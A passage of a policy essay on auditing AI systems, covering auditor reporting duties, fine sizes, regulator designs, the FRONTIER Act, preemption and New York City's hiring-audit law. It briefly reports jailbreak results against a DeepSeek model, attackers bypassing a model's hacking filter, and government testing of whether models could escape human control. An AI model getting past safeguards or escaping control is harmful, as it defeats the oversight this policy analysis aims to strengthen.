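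1. The auditor sends the regulator the full report, with the company's proposed redactions highlighted and a reason beside each.
2. A technical official decides whether publishing each passage would cause the harm the company describes.
3. The auditor states whether the redacted version would mislead a reader about the main findings.
4. The regulator restores passages that the company had no good reason to remove, and sets an expiry date for redactions that protect an unrepaired fault.

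With only a handful of frontier audits a year, officials could check every redaction. While a redaction is in dispute, the company should publish the rest of the report on time.

### When the auditor should alert the regulator

Some findings are too urgent to wait for the final report. Since 1996, Section 10A of the Securities Exchange Act has required US financial auditors to report certain illegal acts. An auditor who discovers a likely illegal act must tell management and make sure the board's audit committee knows, unless the act is clearly inconsequential.

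The auditor must report to the full board if the act has a material effect on the accounts, the company has not taken timely and appropriate action, and the auditor expects this failure to justify resigning or departing from a standard report. The board then has one business day to notify the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and send the auditor a copy of the notice. If the auditor does not receive the copy in time, it must send its own report to the SEC within one more business day, even if it resigns. Private parties cannot sue the auditor over the report's contents.

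Auditors rarely reach the last step. GAO's *Securities Exchange Act* (2003), a review by the investigative arm of the US Congress, counted 29 such reports between 1996 and May 2003. Eight had led to SEC enforcement action, and ten had led to investigations that were still active. The SEC closed the other 11 without formal action, in some cases because the company had corrected the problem.

The accountants' professional body said that the number of reports was low because most companies act once an auditor warns them. According to GAO's *Review of Reporting Under Section 10A*, SEC officials agreed that this was one possible reason, but also suggested that auditors might be deciding that no report was necessary. The second explanation has some support, since by May 2003 the SEC had brought seven actions against auditors for failing to report. Five of the first six actions to settle ended in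 suspensions of one to ten years.

An AI auditor needs a similar duty with fewer conditions and a faster route for emergencies. If the auditor found that criminals were already using the model to attack hospitals, it should tell the company and the regulator at the same time, within 24 hours. If it found only the hidden score, the company could have five working days to correct its report, restrict the model and inform the regulator. If the company did not, the auditor would have one more day to inform the regulator. Smaller faults could wait for the final report.

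Illinois gives auditors no such duty. It also lets developers impose confidentiality terms on them, without an express exception for warning officials. A legislature should add that exception and protect auditors from lawsuits over warnings they make in good faith. Staff may be less frank with an auditor who might report them, but giving the company a first chance to correct most faults should reduce this problem.

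A company could also avoid a bad report by dismissing its auditor before the report is finished. In 2003, companies registered with the SEC had five business days to report an auditor's departure, along with any recent disagreements over accounting or the scope of the audit. The SEC received about 2,800 of these notices in the 2002 fiscal year and used them to look for illegal acts that auditors should have reported. An AI law could easily include the same rule.

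### Incidents that call for a fresh audit

A report can also become wrong after publication. Suppose an audit in March concludes that a model is safe to sell because a filter blocks requests for help with hacking. In June, the company reports that attackers have got past the filter. The audit's conclusion about hacking no longer holds, but its findings about staff training may still be sound.

Brundage and colleagues want each finding to list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and safety settings, and to lapse when one of them changes materially. They also want serious incidents to trigger a new review. After the June incident, a regulator could suspend the hacking conclusion and order a short audit to establish how the attackers succeeded, whether other models have the same weakness, and whether the company reported the incident on time.

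An Illinois act requires officials to review companies' reports of critical safety incidents but does not expressly let them order a new audit. Adding that power could discourage companies from reporting, because each report might lead to an expensive audit. A regulator can limit this effect by ordering audits only after serious incidents and by penalizing concealment more heavily than the incident. Illinois also accepts incident reports from the public, which makes concealment riskier.

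### When a fine is large enough

A fine deters a company that weighs costs against benefits only if the expected fine is larger than the gain from breaking the rule. In symbols, the condition is *p* × *F* > *G*, where *p* is the chance that the state detects and punishes a violation, *F* is the fine and *G* is the gain.

Illinois's maximum fines are $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, or 0.2% and 0.6% of yearly revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue. New York has the same maximums, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Latham & Watkins gives California's maximum as $1 million.

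Those fines may be enough to make the company buy an audit. A missing report is easy to notice, so suppose the chance of punishment is 90%. The expected fine for a first violation is then up to $900,000, which is more than the $450,000 cost of a basic audit. That would not deter a company from skipping a deeper audit that cost $1 million, but the expected fine for a second violation would, since it is up to $2.7 million.

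Hiding the hacking score is harder to detect and more profitable. Suppose the company earns an extra $5 million by releasing the model immediately instead of spending two months on repairs, and the chance of punishment is 20%. The expected fine is at most $200,000 for a first violation and $600,000 for a later one. To deter the company, the state would need a fine of more than $25 million. Better detection alone would not be enough, because even a certain fine of $3 million is less than the gain.

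The cost could be higher. The Attorney General might treat the broken framework, the misleading statement and the defective report as separate violations, with fines of up to $7 million in total. At a 20% chance of punishment, the expected fine would still be only $1.4 million. The company may also lose customers or have to pay damages. But Illinois bases fines on the severity of the violation, so a court may impose much less than the maximum.

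The EU caps penalties at a share of a company's worldwide turnover. Under the DSA, the Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its yearly turnover for an intentional or negligent violation. It can also impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover until the company obeys certain orders.

| Maximum penalty | Company with $500 million in revenue | Company with $20 billion in revenue |
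|---|---|---|
| Illinois, first violation | $1 million (0.2%) | $1 million (0.005%) |
| Illinois, each later violation | $3 million (0.6%) | $3 million (0.015%) |
| EU fine | $30 million (6%) | $1.2 billion (6%) |
| EU daily penalties over 30 days | About $2.1 million | About $82 million |

With a 20% chance of punishment, the $30 million fine costs the smaller company an average of $6 million, just enough to outweigh its $5 million gain. A percentage fine also rises with a company's size, and larger companies usually gain more from an early release. But, like a revenue threshold, it hardly affects a laboratory that depends on investors rather than revenue. A law could avoid this by setting the maximum at 6% of turnover or a fixed sum, such as $50 million, whichever is higher.

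Daily penalties suit faults that continue, because each day of delay adds to the fine. Illinois has a daily penalty, but it is only $1,000 and applies to developers that fail to file a disclosure statement or to correct false information in it. Even the EU's maximum daily penalty may be too low if the faulty model is the company's main product. A company with $500 million in annual revenue and a 20% profit margin makes about $274,000 a day in profit, while the EU penalty would be at most about $68,000 a day.

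### Orders, limits on deployment and lost contracts

When a company can afford to keep paying fines, the regulator needs the power to order it to change the product. Under the DSA, a decision that a company has broken the rules must include an order to comply within a reasonable period. The Commission can also make a company's promises binding and reopen the case if the company breaks them. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage to users, it can order temporary measures before the investigation ends, based on initial evidence of a violation.

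For the hacking model, a temporary order could require the company to switch off the tools that let the model act on other computers, or to limit them to vetted security firms. Everyone else could still use the model to write letters or summarize documents. Withdrawing the whole model would be safer if the company could not separate the dangerous ability from the rest, but it would disrupt hospitals and businesses that had done nothing wrong. The restriction should end when the model passes the re-test, which gives the company a reason to repair it quickly.

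Illinois bars a large developer from operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement, which mainly covers the developer's ownership and contact details. The developer does not have to pass an audit to operate the model. A legislature could require a company to correct the most serious faults found in an audit before it releases its next model, but it would need to define "serious" narrowly so that filing a document late did not block a release.

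Governments can also put pressure on developers as customers. Brundage and colleagues suggest requiring an audit at a specified level before a public body buys AI for high-stakes work such as health care or defense. A company at risk of losing a $100 million contract would have far more reason to fix a fault than one facing a $3 million fine. But some developers sell nothing to governments, and an agency that depends on a company's model may be reluctant to cancel its contract. Agencies could make the threat more credible by keeping a second supplier ready.

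## Dividing the work between regulators, state testing bodies and private auditors

An official who can order a company to switch off part of a model needs to know when to do it, so someone must test the model, read the records and judge whether the company has done enough. A government can employ people for this work, license private firms to do it, rely on auditors that companies hire, or write the rules and check only some companies.

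### Four arrangements compared

| Arrangement | Expertise | Public cost | Speed | Secrecy | Main risk of capture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The state tests models itself | Can use classified knowledge, but pays less than developers | High | Depends on staff and budgets | Secrets stay inside government | Officials want their own country's AI industry to win |
| The state licenses private verifiers | Specialist firms, with officials skilled enough to judge them | Moderate | Slow to set up, then fast | More outsiders see secrets | Verifiers compete by being lenient |
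| The company hires an auditor and the state receives the report | Whatever the company chooses to buy | Low | Fast | The company decides most of what leaves the building | The auditor wants to be rehired |
| The state sets rules and audits selectively | A small, skilled inspectorate | Low to moderate | Products launch at once, but faults can last for years | Few outsiders see secrets | Officials leave powerful companies alone |

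The best way to divide the work depends heavily on how many companies there are. Suppose 400 vendors sell hiring tools and a regulator can audit 20 a year. Auditing all 400 every year would take 20 times the staff. If the regulator picks 20 at random, each vendor has a 5% chance of an audit, so to deter vendors from hiding a fault, the fine must be more than 20 times the profit from hiding it. The regulator could reserve half its audits for vendors with complaints or odd results and keep the rest random so that any vendor could still be audited.

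Few companies develop frontier AI, but they release models often. If five developers each release six important models or updates a year, and a government team needs four weeks to test one, the 30 releases require 120 weeks of work, which three teams could manage. Recruiting those teams is harder, because the developers want the same people. In November 2026, the Carnegie Endowment published a report by Ziosi and 12 co-authors on California's frontier AI law. By then, one author had moved to Anthropic, an adviser had joined OpenAI, and another author worked for the state office that receives incident reports under that law.

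For hiring tools, selective audits are probably the best use of public money. For frontier developers, private verifiers could do most of the routine work, provided the state has at least one team that can repeat their tests. Without such a team, officials have little way to judge an auditor's report.

### What state testing bodies can demand

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's standards agency, concentrates on national security, including whether a model could help with cyberattacks or biological and chemical weapons. The UK's AI Security Institute works on similar dangers, and also tests how well safeguards withstand attack and whether models could escape human control. Both can consult government specialists who have information that a private auditor may not legally see, such as how weapons programs work.

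No statute gives either body the power to demand an unreleased model. Both test such models under voluntary agreements, so a developer can decline, offer too little time or stop cooperating after a harsh result. They therefore have the same reason to stay on good terms with the developer as the outside researchers who reviewed OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face had.

State testing bodies do not need permission to test models with downloadable weights. In *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models* (2025), CAISI reported that a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models it tested. The finding is useful, but CAISI is charged with promoting American AI, so it has an interest in the results of such comparisons. Outsiders should be able to repeat them.

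These results are evaluations rather than audits, because neither body decides whether a company has met a legal duty. A legislature could add that step by giving a state body a right of access and requiring it to send its results to whoever enforces the law. Keeping testers and enforcers separate would help preserve the informal cooperation that testers now rely on, since company staff may speak less freely to someone who can fine their employer.

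### The EU AI Act after the 2026 amendments

The European Union uses several of the four arrangements in a single law. The type of AI system determines who checks it and from what date.

| Type of AI | Who checks compliance | When the main duties apply |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring tools and most other stand-alone high-risk systems | The company itself | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk biometric systems, such as some face recognition | The company if it fully applies the relevant harmonised standards, otherwise a notified body | December 2, 2027 |
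| High-risk AI inside regulated products | A notified body where the rules for that product require one | August 2, 2028 |
| General-purpose models | The developer, with the European Commission's AI Office supervising | Since August 2, 2025, with enforcement since August 2, 2026 |

When vendors assess their own systems, national authorities can still demand documents, test the systems and order corrections. Hiring tools are therefore subject to selective audits as well as self-assessment. How well this works will depend on how often the authorities check, because a vendor that expects no audit can treat its self-assessment as a formality.

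The manufacturer usually chooses and pays the notified body that certifies its product, an arrangement that failed to protect PIP's patients. Under the biometric rule, vendors can also avoid this check once the missing harmonised standards exist, if they apply them in full. The delay in standards therefore increases outside checking in the short run.

For the most capable general-purpose models, the AI Act requires developers to assess and reduce *systemic risks*, dangers large enough to affect the EU as a whole. It presumes that a model poses such risks if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, one-tenth of the Illinois threshold. Developers can show how they comply by signing the voluntary code of practice, which asks them to bring in qualified outside evaluators. A developer may skip the outside evaluation if the model is at least as safe as a comparable one already assessed, or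 if it searched early and found nobody suitable. The second exception is reasonable in a market with few evaluators, but a developer could abuse it by offering terms that no good evaluator would accept.

The AI Office does not have to rely on the code, because it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can do this if the developer's documents do not settle whether the developer complies, or if the Office wants to investigate a systemic risk. It can demand access through the programming interface or by other technical means, including source code. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with $20 billion in revenue, that is up to $600 million.

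This is a much stronger position on paper than CAISI or the AI Security Institute has, but the Office also needs outside help. In 2025 it invited bids for about €9 million of technical assistance in assessing dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. A contractor that also worked for the developers would have a conflict of interest, so the Office needs the same independence rules for its contractors that lawmakers want for auditors.

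### How delegation failed at Boeing

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies that new aircraft are safe, but it has long let manufacturers' employees do much of the checking on its behalf, partly to save money. In 2019 its acting head told the Senate that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion a year to do all the work itself.

Boeing's 737 MAX had a new flight-control program, MCAS, that relied on a single sensor at a time and could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilot. During development, Boeing changed MCAS so that it could move part of the tail about four times as far as originally designed. Key FAA officials did not understand the change, and the agency had delegated much of the detailed review to Boeing. Faulty sensor readings triggered MCAS on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing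 346 people in total.

The House Transportation Committee's final report on the 737 MAX (2020) described how information did not reach the regulator. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to the program and called the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would react within about four seconds. Some of the Boeing employees acting for the FAA knew about the test but did not report it. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of respondents in this role said they had felt undue pressure.

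Unlike Boeing's in-house reviewers, an AI verifier's staff would work for an outside firm, so the developer's managers would not decide their promotions. But the firm might still depend on the developer for its next contract. The developer could also change a model after the verifier has finished, for example by giving it new tools, much as Boeing changed MCAS late in the process.

In 2020 Congress responded by giving the FAA more control over which company employees act for it and by penalizing managers who interfere with those employees. In 2019 the agency had also taken back the job of approving each new MAX for flight, and it returned part of that job only in 2025. A regulator can take work back only if it has kept enough of its own inspectors. An AI law could reserve certain decisions for officials, such as whether a new kind of capability needs new tests, and let verifiers handle work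 that has become routine.

### Regulatory markets

In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield, a law professor, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose delegating the detailed rule-writing as well as the checking. Governments would set the outcomes they want and license private regulators to work out the rules. Each AI company would have to buy the services of one licensed regulator. Governments would monitor the regulators' results and withdraw licenses from those that fell short.

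Proponents of private regulators argue that government officials write detailed rules slowly, rarely know as much as developers do, and cannot match the salaries developers pay. Private regulators could charge enough to hire good people, and competition for clients would give them a reason to invent cheaper or less disruptive methods. A regulator licensed in several countries could also serve a global company under one set of procedures. The original version of California's SB 813 followed much the same plan.

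The plan needs outcomes that a government can measure. Self-driving cars have enough accidents for officials to compare one regulator's clients with another's, but catastrophes are too rare for this. Suppose five developers use a strict regulator and each has a one-in-1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year. There is a 95% chance that none of them causes one in ten years. If a lenient regulator let the risk triple, that chance would still be 86%. The government would probably see equally good records from both regulators, even though companies would know that the lenient one required less of them.

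Officials would therefore have to judge the private regulators' methods, which takes much of the expertise the plan was meant to make unnecessary. Hadfield and Clark can reply that supervising a few regulators is easier than supervising every company. That would save a lot of work in an industry with 500 companies and ten regulators, but little in one with five frontier developers and three regulators, where losing one client could also ruin a regulator.

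How the government pays or punishes regulators matters too. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) uses a mathematical model of competing companies and regulators to compare two schemes. In the model, paying regulators only when they catch unsafe behavior worked badly, because companies learned to behave just well enough for the level of scrutiny they faced, and regulators then had little to gain from better methods. The paper favors paying regulators by default and withholding the money when they miss something they should have found. The model is simplified, and this scheme does not solve the problem of rare disasters, since someone still has to discover what the regulator missed.

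### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

The main federal proposal in the United States combines company-hired auditors with licensed verifiers. It began as the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Reps. Jay Obernolte (R) and Lori Trahan (D) released in June 2026. The draft came out a few weeks after Illinois legislators passed their bill and the White House issued an executive order on AI security, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

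The draft would also have given CAISI a permanent basis in law, with a director appointed by the Secretary of Commerce, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Its most disputed clause, the three-year block on state laws about AI development, would have left states free to regulate how people use the models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The research group LawAI called the draft the best federal attempt so far but said Congress should not pass it in that form. It wanted a narrower block on state laws and somewhat stronger federal powers.

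The sponsors then consulted for seven weeks and reworked the parts concerning the Commerce Department, according to a press release reproduced by Capitol Releases. Obernolte introduced the result, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), on July 23, 2026. Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) presents it as a single national standard aimed at the largest developers. Rep. Suhas Subramanyam, another sponsor, called the bill "not perfect" and only a first step.

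The bill, as the U.S. House of Representatives received it, sorts developers into three tiers, and developers in each higher tier must also meet the duties of the tier below.

| Tier | Who qualifies | Main duties | Compulsory outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | A transparency report for each new model, and incident reports within 72 hours | None |
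| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years | A public frontier AI framework, and regular reports on risks from internal use | Yearly audit of compliance with the framework |
| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending over three years | A written response to each assessment | Assessment by a licensed IVO at least every six months |

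A developer must meet both financial thresholds to enter a higher tier, so a laboratory that relies on investors' money could still avoid the audit. The Commerce Department could raise any of the thresholds but could not lower them as training became more efficient.

OpenAI supports parts of the bill, although it had asked Congress for "capability-based" rules and coverage under the bill depends on computing power, revenue and spending.

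The yearly audit closely resembles the one in Illinois, but a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for companies' frameworks. If those requirements included firm limits on dangerous capabilities, a company could no longer get a clean report by writing a loose framework.

The IVO has the harder task of deciding whether the developer's precautions keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level, which the bill defines as a level outweighed by the model's expected benefits. For example, a model that brings benefits worth $5 billion a year and could cause a $200 billion disaster would pass if the yearly chance of disaster were 1%, an average loss of $2 billion a year, but fail if it were 5%, an average loss of $10 billion. Nobody can yet reliably tell a 1% chance from a 5% chance, so two honest IVOs could reach opposite conclusions. The test also allows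 a very dangerous model to pass if its benefits are large enough, even though the people who benefit may not be the ones at risk.

After a bad assessment, the IVO sends its report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer can't delay or edit it. The developer has 14 days to tell the IVO what it will do about the recommendations. The IVO then has seven days to give a signed opinion on whether that is enough. By day 30, the developer must send the Under Secretary this opinion and a summary of the findings.

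This procedure is good at exposing a weak response, but the bill itself does not require the developer to make the repairs. Instead, the Under Secretary must write rules on when corrective action becomes compulsory. The Under Secretary can also order an extra assessment at any time, for example to repeat a finding or to check a model after an incident. An IVO that learns something undermining its earlier conclusion must report it within seven days.

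Fines are heavier than in Illinois because each day of a violation counts separately, at up to $1 million a day. In the earlier example of the hidden hacking score, the company gained $5 million from an early release and had a 20% chance of punishment. If the violation lasted 60 days, the maximum fine would be $60 million and the average cost to the company would be up to $12 million, enough to make disclosing the score cheaper than hiding it.

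The Secretary of Commerce could order a developer to suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order could last up to 45 days. The developer could ask for a hearing within the first ten days, and the Secretary would have 30 days to decide. A final order would last 90 days and could be renewed on fresh findings. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who did so willfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

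The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", but a catastrophic risk is itself only a possibility of harm. Under a literal reading, the Secretary could act against any model that poses such a risk today, however remote the disaster. Courts could not review a provisional order until a final one replaced it, except on constitutional grounds. A 45-day suspension could cost a developer with $20 billion in yearly revenue about $2.5 billion, so an official could threaten a company with suspension for political reasons. Quick court review of provisional orders would reduce that danger while still letting the Secretary act first.

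The department would learn about models mainly from reports by others. It could read unredacted IVO reports and the evidence behind them, but the bill does not expressly let officials test a model themselves and does not mention CAISI. Like the FAA, the department would therefore be responsible for a decision but depend on outsiders for the facts. Giving CAISI the right to repeat a sample of each IVO's tests would be a fairly small change and would also help the department decide which licenses to withdraw.

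The bill requires the Government Accountability Office to report every year on how many IVOs exist, whether they can meet demand and how independent they are. These reports are useful because the duty to hire an IVO begins only a year after the department licenses one with room for a client. If no suitable firm applied, the largest developers would face only the yearly compliance audit.

The House sent the bill to two committees on the day of its introduction and had taken no further recorded action by early September. Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that Subramanyam was pushing for a committee vote in September and wanted to add rules on containing models after the Hugging Face attack. On December 1, Trahan (2026) argued in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* that voters had backed AI safeguards in the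 midterm elections and that Democrats could not wait until 2028 to deliver them. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then must start again.

### When federal law replaces state law

*Preemption* means federal law overrides state law on the same subject. On catastrophic risk, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. States could still apply their general laws, protect children, regulate how businesses use AI and set conditions for their own purchases.

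The FRONTIER Act's block on state laws is narrower in scope than the earlier draft's. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) said the draft would override a California law requiring summaries of training data, and part of another on labeling AI-generated images. The FRONTIER Act would apparently leave both laws alone, because neither concerns catastrophic risk. New York City could also keep requiring audits of hiring tools, since its law regulates employers. But the draft's block would have ended after three years, while the FRONTIER Act's has no end date.

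The Illinois audit mandate and the main duties in California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act clearly fall within the three areas. A lawyer might read the word "new" as exempting existing obligations, but that reading would defeat the sponsors' aim of a uniform standard. California's registry might survive because it regulates auditors rather than developers, while the ASSURE Act's plan to place evaluators inside companies probably would not survive.

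The sponsors argue that 50 sets of rules would burden developers without making anyone safer. Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states* reports that the White House goes further, calling AI development "an inherently interstate phenomenon" that states should not regulate. These arguments have some merit, since a model trained in one state reaches users in all of them, and the few qualified auditors should not spend their time writing the same report for several governments.

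Critics worry that Congress would remove state protections and put too little in their place. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects to the preemption clause and points out that the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations. AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes frontier AI auditing, was more favorable. In a statement that Capitol Releases reproduced, its US policy director praised the "narrower preemption and strong auditing provisions" but still wanted improvements.

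The timing is a more immediate problem. Suppose the president signed the bill on March 1, 2027. The bill sets no later date for the preemption clause, so states would apparently lose their powers that day. Large developers would not have to publish federal frameworks or hire compliance auditors until March 1, 2028, so for about a year no one could enforce a duty to publish a framework. The department's rules for IVOs would be due in late August 2027. If the department licensed the first suitable IVO in January 2028, the largest developers would have until January 2029 to hire one, and the first assessment might not arrive until the summer of 2029. Congress could avoid these gaps by letting each state rule lapse only when the matching federal duty takes effect.

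A permanent block would also end the experiments that Congress could learn from. Ziosi and her co-authors see California's law as a way to produce real-world evidence for federal policy, and say it should not settle how the country governs advanced AI. They want California to strengthen its evaluation capacity and ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. Their argument supports a federal *floor*, a set of minimum duties that states could exceed. Developers would still face some differences between states, but a state could try monthly reports or embedded evaluators before Congress decided whether to require them everywhere.

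### Accepting another government's audit

Governments can also reduce duplication through *mutual recognition*, in which each keeps its own rules but accepts audits carried out under the other's. Within the EU, for example, a notified body's certificate from one member state is valid in all of them. The AI Act also allows the EU to authorize assessment bodies in other countries with which it has an agreement.

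Suppose four governments each require a $1 million audit of the same developer. If they accepted one shared audit and each paid for $100,000 of extra work on local requirements, the total would fall from $4 million to $1.4 million. The larger benefit would be freeing expert auditors to work on other companies.

Section 17 of the Illinois act is a one-sided version of this, since it accepts compliance with an equivalent federal law. The FRONTIER Act might not qualify, because Section 17 requires independent audits of incident reporting as well as risk assessment. The bill's yearly audit covers compliance with the developer's framework, which must describe how the company responds to incidents, but the duty to report them is in a separate clause. If the federal bill passed with its preemption clause intact, this would hardly matter, because Illinois could no longer enforce its own rule.

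The Illinois approach is better designed than preemption. Developers avoid a second audit when the federal one is good enough, and the state's requirements apply again if Congress weakens the federal audit. The weak point is deciding what counts as equivalent. A law should name the official who decides, require that official to publish the reasons, and require a new decision whenever the state or federal rules change.

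Accepting another country's audits can also spread mistakes. Aviation authorities elsewhere had largely relied on the FAA's approval of the 737 MAX, so an error in the US review also put their passengers at risk. After the crashes, European regulators did their own review before letting the aircraft fly again. A government that accepts a foreign AI audit could keep the right to see the full report and to repeat a few of the most important tests on the version of the model sold in its country.

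## Checking whether an audit regime works: the record in New York and the European Union

Before a government accepts another government's audits, it should know whether those audits lead companies to fix faults. Two laws have required outside audits of algorithms for long enough to provide some evidence. New York City has required bias audits of hiring tools since July 2023. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) has applied to the first very large platforms and search engines since August 2023 and requires a yearly audit of each.

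### What to count

Five measures cover most of what a legislature would want to know.

| Measure | Calculation | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Companies audited, divided by companies the law covers | Nobody may know how many companies the law covers |
| Serious faults found | A count, using a fixed definition of "serious" | A rise can mean worse products or better auditors |
| Faults corrected | Faults that pass a re-test, divided by faults found | A company may repair only the cases in the test |
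| Repeat faults | Corrected faults that return within two years, divided by faults corrected | A company may describe an old fault as a new one |
| Harm avoided | The harm expected without audits, minus the actual harm | Nobody can observe the first number directly |

Suppose a law covers 200 companies and 150 of them undergo an audit. The auditors find 40 serious faults, the companies correct 30, and six of those return within two years. Coverage is 75%, the correction rate is 75% and the repeat rate is 20%. Of the 40 faults, 24, or 60%, stay fixed for the two years.

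Harm avoided is the hardest to measure because measuring it requires a comparison. Suppose the share of jobs with adverse impact falls from 10% to 7% in a city that requires audits, and from 10% to 9% in a similar city that does not. The best estimate of the audits' effect is two percentage points, since one point of the fall would probably have happened anyway. A legislature could get a more reliable estimate by starting the mandate a year early for a random half of companies, much as the Gujarat experiment did with new rules for pollution auditors.

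### Why a high pass rate proves little

Suppose two industries have 100 companies each. In the first, three companies have a serious fault and the auditors find all three. In the second, 30 companies have a serious fault and the auditors find only three. Both industries report a pass rate of 97%, but in the second, 27 of the 97 companies that passed have a serious fault.

To tell these cases apart, a regulator needs to know how many faults the auditors miss. It can estimate this by having two teams examine the same companies separately. Suppose the first team finds 12 faults, the second finds 10, and six appear on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's faults. If it also found about half of all faults, its 10 imply a total of about 20. The teams found 16 between them, so about four remain. The number missed is probably higher if both teams tend to miss the same kinds of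 fault, for example because they use the same AI tools.

Auditors can also pass a company by measuring the wrong thing accurately. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a verification company that monitored public web pages. A check of page length alone would have missed 294 of the 298 pages whose content had changed, because their length stayed exactly the same. They want each important record in an audit to state whether the check was completed, which population it covered, and what the auditor excluded and why. They also want the auditor's rate of false alarms published if its performance has been measured.

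### What New York's hiring law requires

New York City enacted Local Law 144 in late 2021, and it took effect in July 2023 after two delays. It applies to employers and employment agencies that use an *automated employment decision tool* to screen people for jobs or promotions in the city, including remote jobs associated with an office there. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) explains that the duties fall on employers because the city has no authority over software vendors based elsewhere. But most employers lease their tools, so neither they nor their auditors can usually examine the vendor's model or training data.

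Each year, an independent auditor must calculate impact ratios for sex, for race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. The calculation is the same as under the four-fifths rule. If a tool scores applicants without selecting them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median.

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 100 | 50 | 1.00 |
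| White women | 100 | 46 | 0.92 |
| Black men | 100 | 46 | 0.92 |
| Black women | 100 | 34 | 0.68 |

The tool selects 40% of all women and 48% of all men, a ratio of 0.83. The ratio of the selection rate for Black applicants to that for white applicants is also 0.83. Both ratios are above the warning level of 0.8, and only the figures that combine race and sex show the much lower rate for Black women.

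The employer must post the results on its website and tell applicants that it uses such a tool. It does not have to reach any particular ratio, so an employer that published the 0.68 figure and changed nothing would still comply with Local Law 144. Other laws against discrimination would still apply, and a poor result could become evidence in a case under them, so employers have a reason not to publish one. Wright and colleagues calculate that the maximum penalty for not publishing is $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, and point out that a discrimination case can cost much more.

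The city's rules also let employers use data pooled from several users of the same vendor's tool, provided they contribute their own. Pooling can hide a disparity at one employer or in one position, as with pymetrics' results.

### How employers can avoid the law

The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human decisions. The city's rules say that a tool meets this test if the employer does any of the following:

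- relies on the tool's output alone
- gives the output more weight than any other factor
- uses the output to overrule a conclusion based on other factors, including a person's judgment

Suppose two employers lease the same tool. The first gives its score 40% of the weight in hiring decisions, with 30% each for an interview and a work sample. The second gives the score 30%, the interview 40% and the work sample 30%. If neither uses the score to overrule anyone, only the first needs an audit, even though a bad score could easily keep an applicant from getting either job.

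Employers apply this test themselves, and outsiders have no formal way to challenge the result. SHRM, an association of human resources professionals, reports that legislators narrowed the law's scope late in the drafting. The journalist Hilke Schellmann told SHRM that the law was "absolutely toothless" because employers had so much discretion.

### The search for published audits

In October and November 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students look for audits as job seekers might. The researchers drew 391 employers at random from a list made up mainly of companies that hired Cornell graduates or offered many internships. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, searching its website and its pages on two job sites. The researchers then checked the students' findings and asked employers to correct any errors in them.

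| | Employers | With a published audit | With a notice to applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising jobs in the city | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Not advertising jobs in the city | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

Only 11 employers had published both documents in a form that seemed to meet the law's requirements, but the other 380 had not necessarily broken the law. Some may not have used an automated tool, or may have decided that their tool fell outside the law's definition. Others may have been waiting for an auditor, hidden a bad result, or put the documents where the students could not find them. Wright and colleagues call this *null compliance*, meaning that outsiders cannot tell whether a missing audit is a violation.

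The employers' replies did little to settle the question. Of the 26 that answered, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One said it used automated tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York City to comply with the law. Because the law does not require employers to measure bias in human decisions, nobody can say whether that employer's applicants were better off.

The 18 audits came from 13 different reports, because many employers had posted the same report as others using the same vendor. Just nine of the 386 impact ratios in these reports were below 0.8. Wright and colleagues could only speculate about the reason, but thought it unlikely that almost no employer in the sample used a tool with a disparate impact. Employers with poor results may have kept them private, so here too the high pass rate could reflect selective reporting rather than good products.

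The study took place within months of the law taking effect, mostly covered employers of university graduates, and could not detect notices that employers sent only after someone applied. But a separate study by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organization, supports its main finding. The institute found only about 20 employers in the city that had completed and published an audit. It concluded that the law had "resoundingly failed" to create a robust system of third-party audits that made hiring fairer. It partly blamed the assumption that publishing results would be enough, without a duty to stop using biased tools.

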